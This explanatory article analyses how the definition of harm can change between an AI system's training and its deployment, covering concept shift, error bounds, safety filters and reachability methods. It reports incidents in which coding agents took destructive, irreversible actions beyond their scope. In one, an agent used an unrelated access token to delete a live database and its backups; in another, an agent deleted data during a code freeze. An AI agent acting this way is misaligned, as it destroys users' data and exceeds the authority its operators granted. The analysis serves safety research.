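# When what counts as a catastrophe differs between training and deployment

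## What does it mean for the definition of catastrophe to change?

AI systems that have to avoid harm learn what counts as harm before deployment, from labelled examples, failures in a simulator or a written rulebook. They still apply what they learned after deployment, when the people responsible may judge the same act differently. For example, deleting a test copy of a database is routine, but deleting the live copy, which holds customers' records, can stop a business from operating.

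On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a storage volume belonging to the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test version where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that all volume-level backups were lost too, though Railway later recovered the data. When asked to explain, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", as quoted in robotcentral's *AI agent goes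 rogue*. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, observes that people know staging and production are different even where the programming interface treats them alike. The case illustrates how the same command can be judged differently in staging and in production, but it does not show that training caused the mistake.

A harm definition is the rule, written or implied, that sets which outcomes are unacceptable in a given setting. "Catastrophe" means any outcome that the people responsible have ruled unacceptable. This is broader than the everyday sense, since a robot arm brushing against a person can qualify. Training is everything that shapes a system before release, often in a simulated environment with fake websites, files or people. Deployment is the system's use on real work.

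A harm predictor is any learned component that estimates whether an action, a state or a piece of content is unacceptable. In a robot, it may be a safety filter, which overrides actions it predicts will lead to failure. Other harm predictors include guardrail models, which read text or images and allow or block them, and monitors, which watch the actions of an agent. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Its scope is the set of targets and actions it has authority over.

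### The definition as a function

Let x be a situation as the harm predictor receives it, such as a camera image, a message, or a command with its arguments. Let c(x) = 1 if the situation is unacceptable under the harm definition, and c(x) = 0 otherwise. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), an undesired outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Both the cost and the threshold depend on people, so physical measurements alone can't determine c(x). For example, Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

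Now let p(x) be how often each situation comes up. Training has the functions p_train and c_train, and deployment has p_deploy and c_deploy. In a definition change, c_train(x) and c_deploy(x) differ for at least some situations that can occur. In an input shift, p differs but c stays the same. Statisticians call an input shift a covariate shift and a definition change a concept shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define both in terms of inputs x and labels y in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. Their example of a covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when the images are darker but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians.

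A deployed system can face a changed definition and shifted inputs at the same time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives two separate reasons why safety classifiers fail after release: they apply the policy learned in training instead of the deployer's, and the traffic they classify drifts. Input shift is better established in the safety literature. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of distribution shift into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, without a separate category for a changed definition.

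A change in how often harm occurs is something else again. The overall rate of harm is

H = Σ p(x) · c(x),

the sum, over all situations, of how often each one comes up times whether it counts as harm. Imagine an agent that issues delete commands 10 percent of the time and harmless read commands the rest of the time. On scratch databases c(delete) = 0, so H is zero. Move the agent to live databases with the same mix of commands and H jumps to 10 percent, because c has changed. Now suppose that c(delete) = 1 all along and the share of deletions doubles. H doubles too, with the definition untouched. It follows that if c stays fixed, H can move only when p moves, so a change in the frequency of harm under a constant definition is a kind of input shift. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes the same overlap for labels that the input fully determines.

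*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures a case in which harms changed in frequency. It sorts training and test prompts into the same eleven harm categories. Categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts together accounted for 14.0 percent of the training set and 38.6 percent of the test set. After a standard form of preference training, models gave harmful responses to 29.7 percent of prompts in those rare categories, compared with 16.5 percent in the common ones. Some of the gap may come from harder subject matter, but none of it comes from a change in what counts as harmful.

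A change in definition can be hard to detect because the inputs can stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example of swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" while leaving the pictures unchanged. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell that the labels were swapped. The number of errors a changed definition causes depends on how often deployment produces situations that the two definitions classify differently.

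The line between the two kinds of change, however, depends on what x contains. Suppose every command reaches the harm predictor with a reliable tag, "live" or "scratch". Then a single function covers both settings, with c(delete, scratch) = 0 and c(delete, live) = 1, and an agent trained only on scratch databases faces an input shift because it has never seen the "live" tag. Without the tag, the two deletions become the same x with opposite answers. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call the missing variable a hidden context. In one of their examples, a program moved work between computers in a cluster. Whether a machine was overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, but the program could see only queue lengths.

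If z stands for the hidden context, then c_train(x) = g(x, z_train) and c_deploy(x) = g(x, z_deploy), where g is a fuller rule that stays the same. The obvious repair is to include z in x. This works if someone thought to record that context and the training examples include both z_train and z_deploy.

### Four ways the definition comes to differ

What counts as a catastrophe can change because people rewrite the rule, or because the rule stays the same but an action's consequences become real or irreversible. It can also change when someone recognises a harm that no list included, or when a person or system has the authority to take an action in one setting but not in another.

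The definition of catastrophe can change when someone rewrites a rule, and this kind of change is the easiest to spot because it usually leaves a document behind. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause to a content policy that made it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful and only said "happy to help with that". In one of two datasets, two guardrail models trained only to detect harmful content caught violations of the new clause about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they had trained on. A third model, whose training had included such a clause, caught 91 percent of violations of the new clause. A firm that buys a guardrail model can have the same problem without rewriting any rule, because the model was trained on someone else's. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a compact guardrail,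 says that its list of harm categories "encodes one deployment policy" and that operators with a different policy should relabel the data and tune the model again.

The consequences of an action can change even when no rule does. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, deleting a volume through Railway's programming interface was immediate and irreversible, while the same deletion through the company's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the interface, which makes the action less dangerous for every agent that uses it, with no retraining. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a purer example from July 2026. An agent running a database tool called Prisma gave it the address of a live database where Prisma expects a "shadow" copy. Prisma empties the shadow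 copy by design, so the same wipe would have been correct on a scratch database, but here it deleted all 22 tables of a developer's personal project.

A harm that nobody has listed is harder to anticipate. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance, such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships or obligations, to its baseline safety tests for future models. For the same update, it built a new emotional reliance test set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. Automated graders found that the previous version of GPT-5 met the new criteria 50 percent of the time and the updated version 97 percent. Users had presumably relied on the chatbot this way before, but the standard tests had not counted a bad response to them as a failure.

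OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, and warned that its estimates may change as its categories, measurement methods or users' behaviour change. In the notation above, a change in either c or p can change H, and we cannot tell from a published rate which of them changed.

Differences of authority are the most ordinary of the four. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards; organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The same request to probe a program for weaknesses may thus be unacceptable from an anonymous user and routine from a vetted defender. With the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless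 requests. This happens because the stricter definition applies to people whose authority the system cannot check. Timing can matter as much as identity. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent on the Replit coding platform deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody may change production systems. Deleting the data would have been a disaster at any time, but during a freeze even a small, competent edit is a violation.

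Real cases combine these. The PocketOS agent used a token that gave it access to the whole account, far more than its task required, and its actions had real consequences.

### Christiano's model and its oracle

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), formalized the problem of avoiding harm in a 2016 essay, "Learning with catastrophes". He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. In his setup, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1.

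Christiano scores a learning method on two measures: the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the total reward if no such failure occurs. The measures are separate because an average would let a large amount of useful work offset one disaster. The essay also has a batch version, in which the agent first receives many training episodes. Catastrophes during those episodes carry no penalty, and only the reward and the probability of catastrophe at test time count. Developers use simulators this way when they let a virtual robot fall down the stairs a thousand times to keep the real one from falling.

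If disasters in training do no harm, something else has to identify them as disasters. Christiano uses an oracle, which reads a transcript and decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle may be a human reviewer when the system is weak. A powerful system's harmful actions might look innocent to a person, so Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI more competent than the system in training. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. During real episodes there is no time to wait for a reviewer, so the agent has to have learned the oracle's judgements beforehand.

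If we had unlimited access to the oracle, training would be simple in principle. We would search every possible environment for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds none. Nobody can search every environment, so Christiano considers replacing the search with an adversary, a second learning system trained to lead the agent into catastrophe. The adversary receives a reward of +1 when the oracle marks the transcript as catastrophic and −1 when it does not.

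Changing the definition of catastrophe means changing the oracle. Let O_train be the oracle used in training and O_deploy the judgement that applies afterwards. Suppose the search succeeds completely, so that no environment can make the agent produce a transcript that O_train marks as catastrophic. That guarantee does not cover transcripts that only O_deploy would mark as catastrophic. More searching would not help, since the search only collects what O_train marks. The adversary may even make matters worse, because it loses a point for every transcript that O_train does not mark, and so learns to avoid the region where the newly recognised harms lie. The agent, meanwhile, may have earned its reward in that region, for instance by tidying up scratch databases.

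Because the oracle works on stored transcripts, developers who know that the definition has changed can correct for it by running the new oracle on the old transcripts and retraining. The model doesn't cover how anyone would find out that the oracle is out of date.

Oracles can also differ without anyone deciding on a change. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model as their oracle, applying a written policy to each exchange. Its agreement with the human labels in two datasets, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.838 and 0.766, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good agreement, but the model's labels still differed from the human ones on some exchanges.

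### A wrong definition or a different goal

A system can also cause harm because it is pursuing a different goal, even when it knows what the responsible people would rule out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes robustness to changing conditions from having an appropriate objective, since a system can pursue the intended task while its learned behaviour fails to carry over to new conditions. If the system has an outdated definition, the harm predictor's estimate matches c_train instead of c_deploy, and a correct definition, properly learned, would fix the behaviour. If the system has a different goal, the estimate already matches c_deploy, so supplying the definition again changes nothing.

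The two can look identical from the outside. The PocketOS agent's remark about scope suggests that it misjudged what the deletion would affect. But Crane had configured it with explicit safety rules, and it later wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which sounds more like it disregarded a rule it knew. Neither statement settles the matter. Live Science cautions that such confessions are text generated from patterns in the training data and the conversation, and an agent being reproached may produce whatever apology fits.

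A system's actions are better evidence than its own account of its behaviour, and one way to get that evidence is a matched pair of test cases. The two cases present identical evidence but define harm differently, so the right answer changes. For example, the same delete command might appear once under a rule that permits it and once under a rule that forbids it. If the system changes its action when the stated definition changes, it probably lacked the right definition before. If it restates the new definition correctly and deletes the database anyway, not knowing the rule can't explain the deletion, though difficulty applying the rule still might.

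## Can a harm predictor tell that its definition is out of date?

A harm predictor can't tell that its definition is out of date if it has only its inputs. Changing the definition doesn't change those inputs, so the predictor gives the same estimates as before, with the same confidence. Basic probability is enough to work out how many errors the change causes and why they go undetected until somebody supplies new labels or a new rule.

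### How far the error can move

Write c0 for the old harm definition, c_train, and c1 for the new one, c_deploy. The predictor h also outputs 1 for an unacceptable situation and 0 otherwise. Assume for now that the mix of situations stays the same and only the definition changes. For a situation picked at random from that mix, define

- e0 = P(h ≠ c0), the predictor's error under the old definition
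- e1 = P(h ≠ c1), its error under the new definition
- d = P(c0 ≠ c1), how often the two definitions disagree.

Developers can measure e0 before release. What they need to know after the change is e1.

Take any situation where h disagrees with c1. Either h disagrees with c0 too, or h agrees with c0, in which case c0 and c1 must disagree. Every new error is therefore an old error or a situation that the two definitions classify differently, so e1 ≤ e0 + d. Now take any situation where c0 and c1 disagree. The predictor can match only one of them, so it must be wrong under the other. That gives d ≤ e0 + e1, which rearranges to e1 ≥ d − e0. Putting the two together,

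d − e0 ≤ e1 ≤ d + e0.

If the predictor was perfect under the old definition, then e0 = 0 and the new error is exactly d. More generally, the better the predictor has learned the old definition, the closer its new error must be to d.

Where e1 falls in the range depends on where the old mistakes were. Let m be the probability that a situation is one on which the definitions disagree and h was wrong under c0. With only two possible answers, being wrong under c0 in such a situation means being right under c1, so

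e1 = e0 + d − 2m.

The upper limit applies when none of the old mistakes fall where the definitions disagree (m = 0), and the lower limit applies when all of them do (m = e0).

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), a more general bound covers a classifier trained in one setting, the source, and used in another, the target. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

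target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ.

The divergence measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways that matter for the kind of classifier in use. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve.

When the inputs haven't changed, the divergence is zero. We have just seen that e0 + e1 ≥ d for any classifier, so λ is at least d. If one of the available classifiers matches c0 exactly, its errors are 0 and d, so λ equals d and the bound reduces to e1 ≤ e0 + d. The definition change therefore affects the bound only through λ, the one term that nobody can estimate without labels from the target.

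Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler bound with a separate term for the difference between the two labelling rules. They expect this term to be small and concentrate on the divergence. Their running example is a spam filter moved from one group of email users to a new user, where it is reasonable to assume that people mostly agree about what spam is. That assumption is much less safe when a company has just rewritten its content policy, or when an agent moves from scratch databases to live ones.

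More training data labelled under the old definition would not help. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, gives a version of the bound that includes the number of source examples. A hundred times as many examples make the sampling term ten times smaller, but the disagreement between the labelling rules stays the same.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful under the old definition. The new definition adds 60 actions to the harmful ones and drops 20. A predictor that was perfect under the old definition now does this:

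| Actions | Number | Old definition | New definition | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both | 80 | harmful | harmful | alarm |
| Dropped | 20 | harmful | harmless | alarm |
| Added | 60 | harmless | harmful | no alarm |
| Harmless under both | 9,840 | harmless | harmless | no alarm |

The definitions differ on 80 of the 10,000 actions, so d = 0.8 percent and the predictor is still 99.2 percent accurate. But 140 actions are harmful under the new definition, and the predictor flags only 80 of them, or 57 percent. Of the 100 actions it flags, 20 are false alarms.

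Accuracy is a poor guide because harm is rare. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be 98.6 percent accurate under the new definition. A small d can therefore accompany a large change in the cases that matter, so anyone using the bound should compare d with the share of harmful actions, which is 1.4 percent here.

Two imperfect predictors can score the same on a test under the old definition but make different numbers of errors under the new one. Suppose each catches all 100 of the old harmful actions but also raises 50 false alarms, so each is 99.5 percent accurate under the old definition. The bound allows between 30 and 130 errors after the change. If the first predictor's false alarms all fell on actions that the new definition adds, it now catches 130 of the 140 harmful actions and makes 30 errors, 10 misses and 20 false alarms. If the second predictor's false alarms all fell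 on actions that are harmless under both definitions, it catches only 80 of the 140 and makes 130 errors.

### Why unlabelled inputs can't reveal the change

A detector that works without labels computes a statistic from a batch of inputs and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Suppose it raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. If the definition changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the detector receives batches with the same probabilities as before, so it still raises the alarm 5 percent of the time. A larger batch or a better statistic doesn't help, because this argument holds for any batch size and any statistic.

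In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues count a drift detector as valid only if, given enough data, it raises the alarm more often with drift than without it. No detector that reads only inputs meets that standard when only the definition changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also calls this kind of change impossible to detect without labels.

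*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this case on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then flipped the default labels on a growing share of later loans, from 3 percent in 2009 to 25 percent from 2013 onwards. He left the loans' other details unchanged. Four monitors tracked the model's scores, the input features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of confidence. In every year, all four gave exactly the same readings with the flipped labels as without them.

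This had to happen, as Solozobov acknowledges, because none of the monitors used the labels. From 2011 onwards, their combined rating was already "critical" in both runs because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. An operator could easily have taken those alarms as a sign that the monitors would also detect a changed definition, even though the alarms had nothing to do with the labels.

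Solozobov suggests disagreement between several models as another warning sign, but the same argument applies. If nobody has updated the models, they will disagree on the same inputs exactly as often as they did before the definition changed. Disagreement can help if one of the models has since learned from newer labels, but then the information comes from the labels.

Input monitors can still be useful when the inputs change along with the definition. For example, users may write differently after a platform announces a new policy. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors without labels rely on the two kinds of change often happening together. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) state the same limit for the detectors they tested in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. When such a detector fires, it has detected a change in the inputs, and someone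 still has to check whether the definition changed too.

Conversely, a detector that has the labels can catch a change in how labels depend on inputs but miss a large input shift that leaves that dependence unchanged. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated a detector that scores each pair of input x and label y by how likely that label is for that input. In the simulated data, y was on average half of x. Moving the average of x from 0 to 20 and the average of y from 0 to 10 split the data into two completely separate clusters, but y was still half of x on average, and the detector missed the shift. Moving both averages from 0 to just 2 broke the relationship, and the test statistic rose above 10^255.

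Even with labels, some ways of detecting change are unreliable. Many detectors track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises, but Hinder and colleagues show that a model's error and the presence of drift need not move together. For example, if a predictor was wrong under the old definition on exactly 40 of the 80 actions that changed status, it loses 40 correct answers and gains 40, so by the formula e1 = e0 + d − 2m its total error stays the same. A team with access to both definitions can avoid this problem by applying both to the same stored actions and counting the disagreements. This estimates d directly, whatever mistakes the predictor made.

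### Why confidence doesn't help

A harm predictor's confidence does not change when the definition of harm changes, because the predictor computes it from the input and from parameters learned under the old definition. The confidence measures how clearly the old definition applies. If the predictor was 99.9 percent confident that a certain deletion was harmless, it will still be 99.9 percent confident after someone rules that deletion unacceptable.

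*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one of the better methods for estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence. They use labelled data from the training setting to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. They then estimate the error rate in deployment as the share of unlabelled examples below that threshold. The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods on shifts such as corrupted images and unfamiliar subgroups.

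In the example of the 10,000 actions, the predictor made no errors under the old definition, so the method sets the threshold below all of its confidence scores. The inputs haven't changed, so no scores fall below the threshold in deployment either. The method therefore estimates zero errors, when there are actually 80.

Garg and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new input distribution, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if a further assumption determines p(y|x) in the new setting. When only the inputs shift, we can assume that p(y|x) stays the same, so we can reweight the old errors to match the new mix of inputs. When the definition changes, p(y|x) changes too, and the two known distributions don't determine its new value.

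Reweighting the training data, a standard correction for input shift, also fails. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs now arriving. If the inputs haven't changed, every example gets a weight of 1, and retraining reproduces the old predictor. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves results on one and badly damages them on the other. It also proves that unless some classifier does well in both training and deployment, no method can guarantee success without labels from deployment, even if the inputs are similar.

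### When cheap relabelling is enough

Once people notice that the definition has changed, they can label some examples under the new definition and retrain the predictor. How much retraining it needs depends on what information it retains about each situation.

Most neural predictors have two parts. A feature extractor Φ turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer ω turns the features into a decision, so the predictor is h(x) = ω(Φ(x)). A simple repair is to keep Φ fixed and fit a new ω. Because ω has few parameters, a small set of new labels may be enough.

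Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes numbered 0 to 9. They then changed every label y to 9 − y and left the pictures alone. Retraining only the last layer on a small set of relabelled pictures worked better than retraining the whole network on the same set. When the pictures were corrupted and the labels stayed the same, retraining the first block of layers worked best.

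Swapping the labels is an easy kind of definition change, though, because pictures in different classes under the new labels were also in different classes under the old ones, so the network had already learned to separate them. Harm definitions often change in a harder way, by splitting a group of actions that all used to count as harmless.

Go back to the 10,000 actions. Suppose the 60 newly harmful ones are all deletions, and another 540 deletions remain harmless. The old definition permitted all 600. Nothing in training rewarded the predictor for telling them apart, and suppose that it ended up giving all 600 exactly the same features. If Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then ω(Φ(x)) = ω(Φ(x′)) for every possible final layer ω. So a new final layer has to give all 600 the same answer:

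- With no alarm on any of them, it misses all 60 harmful deletions.
- With an alarm on all of them, it catches the 60 but raises 540 false alarms.

Retraining for accuracy will lead to the first option, because it makes 60 errors instead of 540. If the new layer learns to stop flagging the 20 dropped actions, its accuracy rises from 99.2 to 99.4 percent, so the repair looks like a success. But it still catches only 80 of the 140 harmful actions, or 57 percent, the same share as before. Catching all 140 would take 680 alarms, 540 of them false. More labels can't improve this trade-off as long as the features stay the same.

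In general, each distinct set of feature values is shared by some number of harmful actions and some number of harmless ones. The fewest errors that any final layer can make is the sum of the smaller number from each set.

It is less clear how often training merges situations like this. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) describes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using only 20 broader labels. The training method, supervised contrastive learning, pulls examples with the same label together. The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could recover some of the original classes from the network's features. Accuracy on the broad labels only went up during training, but the classifier's accuracy on those original classes rose early and then fell, so the network had learned the finer distinctions and then at least partly lost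 them.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that much more detail within classes can survive training. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained an ordinary classifier on the pairs until it converged. The features within each pair had almost collapsed to a single point. The researchers clustered the small remaining differences to reconstruct labels for the original ten classes. A simple classifier trained on these labels reached 93 percent accuracy on test pictures, nearly matching a network trained on all ten classes from the start. The finer structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

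The two results aren't directly comparable, since the training methods and datasets differ. Airplanes and dogs also look nothing alike, so a network may separate them more easily than two deletions whose file paths differ by one word. Complete merging, as in the example above, is probably the extreme case. Even so, a developer would do well to test whether the features still separate the cases that the new definition treats differently.

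If the final layer doesn't represent the distinction, an earlier layer might. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) finds that lower layers can keep distinctions between subclasses that the final layer has lost. A repair can then keep the network up to that lower layer and replace everything above it. If no layer has kept the distinction, the feature extractor needs retraining too. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that was trained to distinguish cats from dogs and now has to distinguish white animals from black ones. It recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch. Retraining can't help if the distinction depends on context that the input doesn't record.

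### What does help

Labels made under the new definition help most directly. The old labels can still be useful alongside them, since 9,920 of the 10,000 in the example remain correct. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of its error on the new labels, with weight α, and its error on the old labels, with weight 1 − α. When the inputs haven't changed, this average differs from the true error under the new definition by at most (1 − α)λ. In the example, with λ = d = 0.8 percent and equal weights, the difference can be up to 0.4 percentage points, or 40 actions in 10,000. That is large compared with the 140 harmful actions, so mixing in old labels indiscriminately is risky.

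A written statement of the new definition lets people find the stored examples it affects, relabel those and keep the rest. If the definition is precise enough to determine the right label for each input, it also satisfies the assumption in Garg and colleagues' proof.

Knowing partly how the two definitions are related can save reviewers work. If the new definition only adds harms, every old "harmful" label is still correct and reviewers need to recheck only the "harmless" ones. If the example had the 60 additions but not the 20 removals, all 100 alarms would still be justified, although the predictor would miss 60 of the 160 harmful actions.

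Sometimes no new labels are needed because the relationship between the old and new definitions is known. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $100 without approval, and the company lowers the limit to $50. A predictor that estimates the size of each payment needs only a new threshold. But if a predictor retains only whether a payment exceeds $100, it treats a $60 payment the same as a $10 one, and changing its threshold will not separate them.

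## What happens to a robot's learned safety filter when failure is redefined?

When people redefine failure, a robot's learned safety filter keeps preventing the old failure. It may act too late to prevent the new one, and because it learned an escape route as well as a boundary, it may even steer the robot into the new failure. How much of the filter remains usable depends on how it learned what to avoid.

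### Costs, critics and reachability

The simplest method is to penalise the robot for harm during training. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. The robot gained 30 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision. In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot instead maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, such as the expected number of collisions, below a limit. Both methods use the definition of harm during training, and the finished policy has no explicit collision rule that an engineer could edit.

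O'Brien and colleagues ran their robot through 100,000 test scenarios, and 5.47 percent ended in a collision. To predict the collision rate in new conditions, they reweighted these results by how often each kind of scenario would occur there. This amounts to computing H = Σ p(x) · c(x) with new scenario frequencies p and the old collision results c. If near misses started to count as harm, somebody would have to relabel the stored results before reweighting them.

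A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance of a later failure, so that the robot can reject an action before any harm occurs. Let c be 1 if the current step is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives distant failures less weight. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in two steps gives Q = 0.81. The robot rejects any action whose Q is above a threshold, such as 0.1. Every one of these estimates goes back to the c used in training.

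Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, works out whether any sequence of actions could still avoid failure. Let l(s) be the margin to failure in state s, positive when the robot is outside the failure region and negative inside it. For collisions, l can be the distance to the nearest person. The value function is

V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) ),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The recursion takes the best available next state, looks up its value, and keeps the smaller of that and the current margin. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure has already happened or no action can prevent it. The states where V is negative form the unsafe set, which contains the failure set and usually extends beyond it.

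The filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act as long as V stays above zero, or above a small buffer. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V.

### How a new margin spreads through V

Suppose a robot rolls down a ramp from A to B and can't stop at either. At B it has to turn into bay C or bay D, where it stays. Bay C is already off limits. Then someone rules that D is off limits too:

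| State | Old margin l | Old V | New margin l | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the old definition, V(B) = min(2, max(−1, 1)) = 1, and A has the same value. Under the new one, both of B's exits are failures, so V(B) = min(2, −1) = −1, and A again has the same value. Changing D's margin therefore changes the values of A, B and D. Marking D as forbidden without updating the rest of V would still let the robot start down the ramp.

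The filter's choice of action is also out of date. If the robot is about to enter C, the old filter overrides it and sends it to D. Driverless cars have had a similar problem with their fallback, which is to stop.

In the next example, V is wrong at every state. A robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a person and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 2² / (2 · 2) = 1 m to stop. If failure means touching the person, l is the distance d, and

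V(d, v) = d − v²/4,

which is the gap that remains once the robot has stopped. V reaches zero at a distance of 1 m, so the filter brakes there.

Now suppose coming within 0.5 m counts as failure. A correct filter would brake at 1.5 m, but the old one still brakes at 1 m. After half a metre of braking, v² = 4 − 2 · 2 · 0.5 = 2, so the robot crosses the new limit at about 1.4 m/s. It needs another 0.7 seconds to stop, and by then it has reached the person.

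A faster approach doesn't change the speed at the limit. A robot doing 4 m/s starts braking 4 m away and also crosses at 1.4 m/s, because the old filter applies the same braking curve to every robot. A robot doing only 1 m/s crosses without slowing, because the old filter wouldn't make it brake until it was 0.25 m away. With a 0.1 m buffer, the 2 m/s robot would brake slightly earlier but still cross the limit at about 1.3 m/s.

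This error is easy to fix. The new margin is l − 0.5 everywhere, so the new value is V − 0.5 everywhere, and comparing the old V with 0.5 instead of 0 gives exactly the right filter. As with the predictor of payment sizes, a new threshold is enough because V still contains the distance. A margin trained only on images labelled "contact" and "no contact" might not contain it. Closing bay D doesn't shift the margin uniformly, so a change like that generally requires recomputing V.

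### Blockers trained on human decisions

Early work on learned filters took the definition of failure from a person's decisions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an AI agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose what would count as one in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

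In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent with oversight caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was a harder case. The final Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but an earlier version had failed. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, where points were easier to earn. After 16 million frames, it found that it could do this by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. Small labelling errors are likely to matter this much when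 old data is relabelled under a new definition.

Saunders and colleagues' Pong Blocker replaced every forbidden action with the move "up". If the forbidden zone were moved from the bottom of the screen to the top, the Blocker wouldn't stop the paddle from drifting into it, and would push the paddle towards it whenever the paddle came near the bottom. Saunders and colleagues didn't test such a change in definition.

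They also estimated the human time needed to collect examples by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes required. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Examples of a newly recognised harm that rarely happens would be just as slow to collect by watching, so old recordings that someone can relabel are valuable.

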